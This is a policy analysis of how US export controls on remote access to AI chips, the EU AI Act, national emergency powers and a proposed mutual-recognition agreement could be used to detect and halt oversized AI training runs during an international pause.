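The Export Administration Regulations can require a license for three kinds of transaction. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" changes its user or its use within one foreign country. Whether a transaction needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For example, a Norwegian company might be able to buy H100 chips without a license, while the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one.

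Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations also cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this holds even if the goods contain no American parts and never pass through the United States. Without this rule, the controls would miss many AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced models.

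The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has much less power to enforce export rules abroad than to write them. Its agents can't enter a data center in Johor without Malaysia's permission. BIS can refuse licenses for the operator's next chips or put the operator on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. Either step is a serious threat to a company that wants to grow, but a weaker one to an operator that already has enough chips to last through a pause.

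### Why renting computing power was not an export

A customer who rents a chip sends it code and data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS decided in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export rules don't apply to this service, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It took a similar view of programs on an American server that foreigners could use but not download.

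The distinction became important once the United States restricted AI chips for China. In October 2023 BIS extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips through foreign subsidiaries, but they could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips to China.

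Heim and Egan examined this gap in a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. They advised against a blanket ban on cloud access because a provider can monitor rented chips and cut a customer off, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it is abroad. They preferred narrower controls on training frontier models, which are closer to what a pause would need than the rule BIS eventually issued.

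### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups, described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Companies in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited chips, unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. BIS would normally refuse licenses for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, enough for a single 90-day training run of roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

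The rule would therefore have limited how much computing power could build up in most of the world, whoever was using it. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS also warned chip suppliers to treat a cloud provider's training of models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. The warning gave suppliers a reason to ask questions, but it didn't prohibit renting computing power to Chinese companies in general.

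The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem more directly by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, to remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law as of November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

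BIS went ahead without the bill and published an interim final rule on November 19. The rule takes effect immediately, while the agency collects comments until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

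### What the rule requires

The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides on applications case by case.

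The National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4 racks |

A threshold set in total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for better hardware, because fewer chips are needed to reach it as each chip gets faster. But TPP measures only speed, so the rule treats a one-week rental and a one-year rental of the same chips alike. A pause limits total computation, so it would also need to count the length of the rental.

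**Knowledge and customer checks.** Under export law, a supplier that is aware something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so it can't protect itself by waiting for proof. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and produce it on request. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. This is meant to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers used a 25 percent ownership test, but the wording quoted by the National Law Review contains no minimum share.

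If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed, until it resolves the doubt, to know that the use is prohibited. This provision would be valuable in a pause because a Malaysian operator with confidentiality agreements would have to choose between disclosing something about its customers and losing its chip supply.

BIS extends its export controls to chips already installed abroad by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody touches the machine. The operator then needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original purchase (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers that the new rule allows to ship without a license must warn recipients of this requirement. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it has no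 exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

**Intermediaries.** The rule also covers indirect access, including computing power that a Chinese company obtains through another firm, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a license is also required when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company. A chip owner would therefore have reason to ask resellers who their customers are and software companies whom they are training models for. But the license requirement still depends on knowledge, which the owner may not have if a reseller gives a plausible false answer.

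Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A slow decision by BIS could therefore hurt an operator that applied promptly. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" here, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. A grace period this long would be a serious mistake in a pause, because a developer could complete a 90-day training run before it expired.

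The license requirement doesn't apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. This lets Chinese online shops and social networks keep using foreign data centers. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A pause might need similar exemptions, perhaps for weather models, but someone would then have to check what the chips were doing, and that would be hard for a supplier in another country.

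BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

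License applications and monthly reports may be more useful for enforcing a pause than the export restriction itself, because they would give the American government a partial list of the new chips entering five countries. The list would omit chips delivered before the rule and Chinese chips sold by Chinese companies. BIS would also need the host country's help to confirm that a chip was still at its reported address.

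### Whether rentals from unrelated operators are "linked"

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers" as well as within a single one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so two buildings hundreds of kilometers apart may count as one. A cloud company that spreads a Chinese customer's work over several of its own sites would have to add together the computing power of those sites.

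It is less clear whether the totals are combined when a developer rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated companies. Each rental comes to 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, and together they come to 22.2 million. If the developer uses both for one training run, its own software exchanges results between the sites and balances the work, which could make them digitally linked. But "a unified whole" seems to describe data centers whose operators have connected them, and the definition as the law firms present it doesn't settle whether a customer can create the link. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists distributed capacity among the questions that companies need to examine, and Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on how BIS adds up the totals.

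Even the broader reading might achieve little. Neither operator would need a license unless it knew about the other rental, which it normally wouldn't. A developer that split pretraining and reinforcement learning between the two sites wouldn't need to link them, because it could copy the model from one to the other.

The rule also measures computing power by site rather than by developer. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive at a data center or group of linked data centers. Ten unrelated Chinese startups that each rent 100 H100s at the same site therefore exceed the threshold together, with 15.8 million TPP, although none of them could train a very large model. A single Chinese developer with 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked sites stays below the threshold at every site, but its 14,000 chips could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than four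 times a pause limit of 10²⁵.

Stretching the definition of "linked" would be a poor substitute for a clearing house, because each operator would still have to find out for itself what its competitors had rented out.

### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 statute supports the whole rule. The statute gives the government power over exports, reexports and transfers of items, but renting out computing power is a service, and BIS had long advised that it was outside its regulations. The new rule also applies to foreign companies that provide the service from abroad. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and Congress has not yet provided them.

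The government presents the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese company already needed a license to receive the chips, so BIS argues that the company shouldn't be able to get the same computing power by using chips in another country. On this view, BIS is still regulating chips by placing conditions on what their owners may do with them, as it has long done for uses connected with weapons.

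This argument is fairly strong for new sales and for real changes of use. The 2018 statute defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. An operator that switches its chips from serving a Malaysian bank to serving a Chinese developer arguably makes such a change. The argument is weaker if the operator has served the same Chinese customer since the chips arrived, because the use hasn't changed. WilmerHale finds a related problem in the 90-day provision, where BIS tells existing providers to get a license but doesn't identify the prohibition that the license would lift.

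A company would find it hard to challenge the rule in court because the statute exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for judicial review. It would have to make a harder argument, for instance that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Doubt about the rule's legality could still weaken enforcement. Operators might delay compliance while they waited for a ruling, and foreign governments would have a reason to refuse help.

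The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt, but it wouldn't authorize a pause. Congress has described the Act's purpose as restricting "foreign adversaries' ability to access technologies" through the cloud, and a developer in London or San Francisco is not a foreign adversary. A pause statute would need a separate power to restrict training above the limit, whoever does it.

### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

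BIS also claims that some of these rentals have needed a license since 2023 under an older provision, section 744.23, which covers chips exported for a company headquartered in China. According to BIS, this includes cases in which the Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS says companies that broke this rule should report themselves.

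The older provision and the new one use different tests:

| Rental by a Chinese company | Computing power | Share of the site | License test met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s | 9.5 million TPP | 60 percent | Older provision, as BIS reads it |
| 2,000 of 100,000 H100s | 31.7 million TPP | 2 percent | New section 744.24 |

The National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed unnoticed for years. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't expressly include chips in someone else's data center. Other firms are more cautious. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports only that Chinese companies had been able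 to rent chips abroad.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement to another section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had survived (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exports to companies headquartered in China had required a license since November 17, 2023, even if those companies were located elsewhere.

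That guidance covered companies that receive chips, so it didn't settle the status of companies that rent them. It also allowed genuine data center operators to keep using their chips for the time being, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An operator could reasonably have concluded that its rentals were safe.

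BIS's own conduct is the best evidence against its claim. It published two opinions that rentals weren't exports, treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign in 2025, and backed a bill to give it power over remote access. The claim is most plausible when an operator bought chips to fill a data center for one Chinese customer, since those chips could fairly be described as "for" that customer, and much less plausible for a general cloud provider with one large Chinese client.

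The dispute matters to a pause because detection depends on operators telling the truth about their customers. An operator that expects punishment for past rentals has a reason to hide them. A pause law could avoid this by applying only to future runs and protecting companies that disclose existing ones before a set date.

### The rule as a model for a pause

Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The two sets of restrictions would then apply to quite different cases:

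| Customer and work | License under section 744.24? | Forbidden by the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, run of 2 × 10²⁶ in Texas | No | Yes |
| American developer, same run in its own data center in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| French developer, same run in Norway | No | Yes |
| Chinese developer, same run on chips rented in Virginia | No | Yes |
| Chinese company, chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | No |

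Chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 doesn't cover them. This rule therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese developer that needs a license to rent chips in Johor from renting the same chips in Virginia without one.

The American cases matter more for a pause. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and export law can't stop an American company from using its own chips at home. The United States would need a domestic statute first. Without one, a pause based on export law would bind foreign developers and leave their American competitors free to continue, so other governments would have little reason to cooperate.

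With a domestic limit in place, BIS could adapt parts of the rule to data centers abroad. It could base the restriction on the size of the run instead of the customer's nationality, and define training above the limit as a restricted use. Starting a forbidden run on installed chips would then count as a change of use, and the operator would need a license, which BIS would refuse. The duty to identify the final customer and the presumption against silent operators could stay unchanged.

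License conditions can also bind operators. Under a January 2026 policy published in the Federal Register, recipients of certain chips in China must screen users to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS could similarly require a foreign data center to report large training runs and suspend them on request as a condition of receiving chips. Operators would agree to those terms when they wanted the chips, before any emergency. But BIS can attach conditions only to sales that need a license, and many sales to allied countries don't.

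China would remain largely out of reach. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules. A cloud company in Europe might take that seriously because it also buys from Nvidia. A Chinese developer that uses Ascend chips in a Chinese data center has much less to lose, and only its own government could make it stop.

BIS's new rule lets it act faster in urgent cases abroad by notifying a company individually that it needs a license to send specified items to certain people or destinations. During a pause, BIS could use such a notice to block a shipment of chips to a suspected site within days. But the notice wouldn't switch off the chips already there, so a training run could continue until the operator or the host country stopped it.

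## Ordering a stop that several jurisdictions will carry out

To halt a run on installed chips, a stop order has to bind the cloud provider or whoever operates the data center. When the developer, the provider and the data center are in three different countries, no single government clearly has the power to issue that order.

Suppose a pause forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A French developer rents 40,000 H100 chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider for 60 days. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, or 8.2 × 10²⁵ over the rental. On the last day, the developer extends the contract by a month. The clearing house projects a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sends an alert, 13 days before the run would pass the limit.

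### From the alert to the halted run

| Step | Who acts | Power needed | Cost of delay or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Provider | Order to keep logs and readings | Lost records can make a violation impossible to prove |
| Question the customer | French authority | Order to answer by a deadline | Each day adds 1.4 percent of the limit |
| Decide | Pause authority | Right to act on a projection | A wrong decision idles chips that rent for $1.9 million a day |
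| Issue the order | American and Malaysian authorities | Authority over the provider and the site | If one country refuses, the run may continue |
| Save the state and suspend | Provider | Right to interrupt a customer's work | Unsaved work is lost |
| Confirm the halt | Malaysian inspectors | Right to enter and read meters | A hidden run continues |
| Hear the appeal | Court | Power to lift the order and award damages | A slow court prolongs a mistaken stop |

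Preservation comes first because the developer may start deleting or moving data once it knows about the inquiry. It also takes little storage, since nine readings per second from 40,000 chips over 60 days would fill about 7 terabytes. In criminal investigations, American law already requires a provider to keep existing records for 90 days at an agency's request, and the agency can renew the request for another 90.

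The developer may have a good explanation for the alert, such as wanting the extra month only for inference. France is best placed to demand that explanation because it has authority over the company's managers. The provider can then check the explanation against its own readings. Two days should be enough time for the developer to reply. If it doesn't, the authority could presume that the total belongs to one run, much as BIS now presumes the worst of data centers that won't identify their customers.

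The decision is difficult because the developer hasn't yet broken the rule. If the authority waits for a violation, the finished model may exist before anyone acts, and a stop order can't undo that. The authority could instead immediately issue an order that takes effect only when the run reaches the limit. The developer would keep its chips for most of the 13 days and could use the time to contest the order. But this works only if someone has measured the run accurately. At 50 percent utilization instead of 40, the same chips would already have passed 10²⁶ FLOP on day 59, before the alert.

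Suspending a run does little technical damage if the provider lets the developer save it first. Large runs break down often, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything the training software needs to resume. If the last checkpoint is an hour old, an abrupt stop wastes about $80,000 of rented computing. If the checkpoints are lost as well, the stop wastes 60 days of computing, worth $115 million.

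A checkpoint also gives the developer the easiest way around the order, which is to copy it and resume the run with another provider. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint might take up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about three hours. The order should therefore go to every provider in the scheme at the same time, and the provider in Malaysia should block copying until it has sealed the checkpoint. It could do this by encrypting the checkpoint with a key divided between the developer and a court, so that neither could decrypt it alone. These steps don't help if the developer already keeps copies elsewhere, as a careful company would.

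Heim and colleagues compare a provider in this role to an airline that must refuse to board certain passengers. But a provider may not know which of a customer's jobs is the forbidden run, whereas an airline can identify the passenger. Suspending the whole account would also shut down any chatbot or medical service the customer runs there. The order should name the cluster and exempt the rest of the account.

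An inspector can confirm the halt by reading the power meter. The 40,000 chips and their share of the building's other equipment draw about 56 megawatts at full load, and consumption should fall sharply when the chips stop. If the order lets the developer use the chips for inference, consumption may hardly change, and the inspector needs the provider's readings to tell what the chips are doing.

### What the authorities could demand today

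No law in the three countries forbids a training run because of its size, so their authorities could not order a halt merely because a run exceeded a pause limit. Several authorities could still demand information, and a few have emergency powers that might apply to the run on other grounds.

| Authority | What it could demand now | Closest power to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| France | Company, tax and employment records; help from the European Commission | A judge can order urgent measures against imminent harm |
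| European Commission | Information about the model, and access to it | Keeping the model off the EU market |
| United States | Provider's records, wherever it stores them, in a criminal case | Emergency order against a foreign customer |
| Malaysia | Import and electricity records; evidence of a crime | Suspending a licensed service for public safety |

Under the French code of civil procedure, a judge in urgent proceedings may order whatever is needed to prevent imminent harm or end a "manifestly unlawful" disturbance. Without a pause law, the training run isn't unlawful, so the applicant would have to prove that this run was about to cause harm. That would be very hard because the model doesn't exist yet.

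Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998 is broader. In a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, the king or a minister he authorizes can suspend a licensee's services or take temporary control of them. Cloud providers have needed a license under this act since 2022. A minister could try to use this power against a dangerous training run, but he would have to treat one customer's computation as a matter of public safety, probably relying on a foreign government's warning.

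American export law gives Washington little direct help here, because the customer isn't from an embargoed country and an American provider may not have needed a license for its chips in Malaysia.

### Agreements that deliver records

Governments have spent years negotiating faster access to electronic evidence abroad. The results would help with the first two steps of the procedure.

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. The act also allows agreements that let foreign governments send orders directly to American providers, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. Since August 2026, a European Union regulation on electronic evidence has let a French prosecutor demand records from any provider that serves customers in the Union. The provider normally has 10 days to respond, and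 8 hours in an emergency. The United States and Malaysia also have a mutual legal assistance treaty.

All these arrangements serve criminal investigations. Until exceeding the limit is a crime, a prosecutor can't use them to investigate a run just for being too large. Even then, they would produce only billing data, logs and messages. A provider that had handed over everything within eight hours could lawfully keep the customer's chips running.

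### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches training

The European Union's AI Act looks like the best candidate for a power to halt training, because it has a compute threshold and applies to companies anywhere that offer models in the Union. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models, including through fines, from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has sole authority over these duties, so French regulators have to go through its AI Office. (The act calls the developer of a model its "provider". Here the word still means the cloud company.)

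Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, and request access to the model, including source code. Article 93 lets it request that the developer take steps to comply with the act, mitigate a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores these requests risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

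The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights (its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that nobody can see what the evaluators are doing. The regulation has applied since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

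None of these articles mentions halting a training run, and other parts of the act suggest that the Commission can't order a halt. *Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute also publishes, the exclusion covers product-oriented development as well as pure science.

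The AI Act arguably applies to some models before their release. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be long before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run." The Commission's FAQ also treats a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if the internal process is essential for a service to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The act could therefore already apply to a developer that used an unreleased model in this way.

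These arguments support an early duty to report and manage risks, but not a power to stop the computation. The closest power is in the implementing regulation, which lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order requires a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement. The regulation describes these measures as "including" keeping a model off the market, so the Commission might argue that it could also suspend training. The developer would reply that an implementing regulation can't override the exclusion in the act itself, and that seems the stronger argument. Size alone wouldn't be an infringement, though a failure to notify could be.

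In the hypothetical case, the French developer passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 8. If it plans to sell the model in the Union, the Commission should have heard of the run by day 22, more than five weeks before the clearing house's alert. The Commission could ask what the run is for and warn that it may keep the model off the European market. A French company would probably take that warning seriously, but a developer with few European customers, or one that wanted the model mainly to speed up its own research, would have less to lose.

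The ordinary procedure for fines is also too slow to stop this run. A developer gets at least 21 days to comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings, and the run will reach the limit in 13 days.

### Emergency powers in the United States and China

The main American statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president can use it after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He may also block property during an investigation, which is close to the temporary stop a pause would need.

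A rental contract with a French company involves a foreign interest, so a president could probably forbid an American provider to keep serving it. The president would have to declare an emergency, which courts rarely question, but wouldn't have to prove that the run exceeded a particular limit. However, the act exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer might argue that its data and model are exempt too. The power is also weaker if a separate Malaysian subsidiary owns the chips, because the act covers only people and property under American jurisdiction.

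An American developer training models in the United States with American money would be largely out of reach, since no foreigner has an interest in the transaction. A president who ordered such a developer to stop without a statute would face the precedent of the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against Harry Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

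Chinese law gives the government more discretion. Article 24 of the 2021 Data Security Law provides for a national security review of any data processing that affects or may affect national security, and makes the review's decisions final. Training a model involves processing data, so officials could plausibly use a review to halt it. The Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident, if the State Council approves. That might cut a cluster off from outside networks, but its chips could continue training.

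Neither law contains a compute limit. China's rules on generative AI resemble the EU's in that the 2023 interim measures don't apply to organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Beijing could therefore halt a run on security grounds, but not for breaking a published rule. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether China was enforcing a pause consistently, and a Chinese developer stopped by a final decision could not appeal in the way that American or European companies would expect.

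### When obeying one order breaks another law

If Washington ordered the provider to stop the French developer's run, the provider would also have to consider its duties in the other two countries. Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules. The European Union's law dates from 1996 and lists specific American sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran. An American stop order isn't on the list, but the Commission could add the law authorizing it if the Union regarded the order as an attack on a European company.

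A 1968 French law could obstruct the investigation sooner. It prohibits giving foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence, except through channels that a treaty or other law provides. If an American agency asked the developer for its training logs, the developer would have to notify the French government and might have to wait before handing them over. The agency can avoid this by asking through the French authority, as in the procedure above.

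China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 goes further by barring anyone from carrying out or assisting with discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organizations, and it lets the victims sue for damages in Chinese courts. If the developer were Chinese, an American provider with business in China might have to choose between a penalty at home and a lawsuit in China. Much would depend on whether the limit counted as discriminatory. A limit that applied equally to American developers would be easier to defend than one aimed at Chinese companies.

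Cloud contracts are another obstacle. They usually let the provider suspend a customer whose use breaks the law or exposes the provider to liability. An order from a government with authority over the provider should meet that condition, but a request from a foreign government may not. A provider that complied with such a request anyway could owe the customer damages.

### How Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy

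Microsoft ran into this problem in India in July 2025. Nayara Energy operates a large Indian refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns part of it. On July 18, the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Microsoft then stopped serving Nayara, which sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licenses.

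Neither India nor anyone else is reported to have ordered Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara, an Indian refiner. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the Union, and others for business they do there, and Microsoft had to judge for itself whether they covered a customer in India. Nayara called the decision a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified it. Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian email provider Rediff as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

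Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's services within ten days of the sanctions, though the exact date is uncertain. ThePrint dates the suspension to Monday, July 28, also the day the court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, just before the scheduled hearing, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025). Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was in discussions with the EU about keeping the service going.

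The two accounts of how the case ended differ slightly. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favor, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew the petition after its services were restored. Either way, Microsoft acted before the hearing, so the court didn't have to decide whether European sanctions excuse a company from a contract in India. The lawsuit probably hastened Microsoft's reversal, but the talks with the EU may also have contributed.

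Microsoft's part in Nayara's troubles was also limited. The refinery had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

The case suggests that during a pause, a global provider can cut off a customer abroad without help from the customer's government, but may not be able to keep it cut off. The French developer could ask a Malaysian court to order its chips back on, and if the court did so after two days, the stop would have delayed the run by only two days. If Malaysia had no pause law, the provider could cite only a foreign order in its defense.

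### An American order that took effect within hours

The United States government cut off access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even faster in June 2026. Fable 5 was the company's newest widely available model, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

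Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. They were worried about a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that other public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

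The order affected many more people than it named. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone instead of trying to sort users by nationality. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions on its models. According to DW, the government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other conditions. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ending the restrictions is dated June 30, 18 days after the directive. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained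 access to Fable 5 on July 1.

This order concerned access to finished American models, so it doesn't establish a power to halt a French company's training run. It shows how fast a company complies when its own government has clear power over it, and how costly a mistake could be without a quick appeal. Eighteen idle days would cost about $35 million in rent for the cluster in Malaysia. In the Nayara case, the customer could go to court immediately, but there was no order for a court to review on its merits.

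### What a mutual-recognition agreement would contain

Under mutual recognition, one country carries out another's order without reopening the whole case. The European Union already does this for criminal assets. Its 2018 regulation on freezing and confiscation orders lets a French court, for example, freeze a bank account in Poland. In urgent cases, the Polish authority has 48 hours to decide whether to recognize the order and another 48 to carry it out. The owner can challenge the reasons for the order only in France. If Poland has to pay damages for a wrongful freeze, France normally reimburses it.

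Much of this would transfer to a stop order, although the EU's members share a court and a body of law that France, the United States and Malaysia don't have. Their agreement would have to supply more of the rules itself:

| Problem in the hypothetical case | Clause |
|---|---|
| Malaysia has no law against the run | Each member makes runs above the same limit illegal, and counts FLOP in the same way |
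| Three governments might each wait for another to act | The developer's home country decides; if it doesn't within two days, the host country may |
| The run passes the limit in 13 days | Members carry out an urgent order within 24 hours of receiving it |
| The alert may be wrong | The order lapses after 10 days unless a court confirms it |
| The developer can resume elsewhere | All members notify their providers at the same time |
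| A checkpoint is worth stealing | The provider seals it, and no government may inspect or copy it |
| A court in Malaysia could restore the service | Local courts may correct mistakes of identity or scope, but not review the reasons |
| The provider may face lawsuits or blocking laws | Obeying a valid order is a complete defense in every member country |
| A mistaken stop costs $1.9 million a day | The country that issued the order pays |

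The first clause matters most. Once the run is illegal in Malaysia too, the provider has a defense under local law, Malaysian police can collect evidence, and the treaties on electronic evidence apply. The clause also rebuts the charge of discrimination, since the same limit binds each member's own developers.

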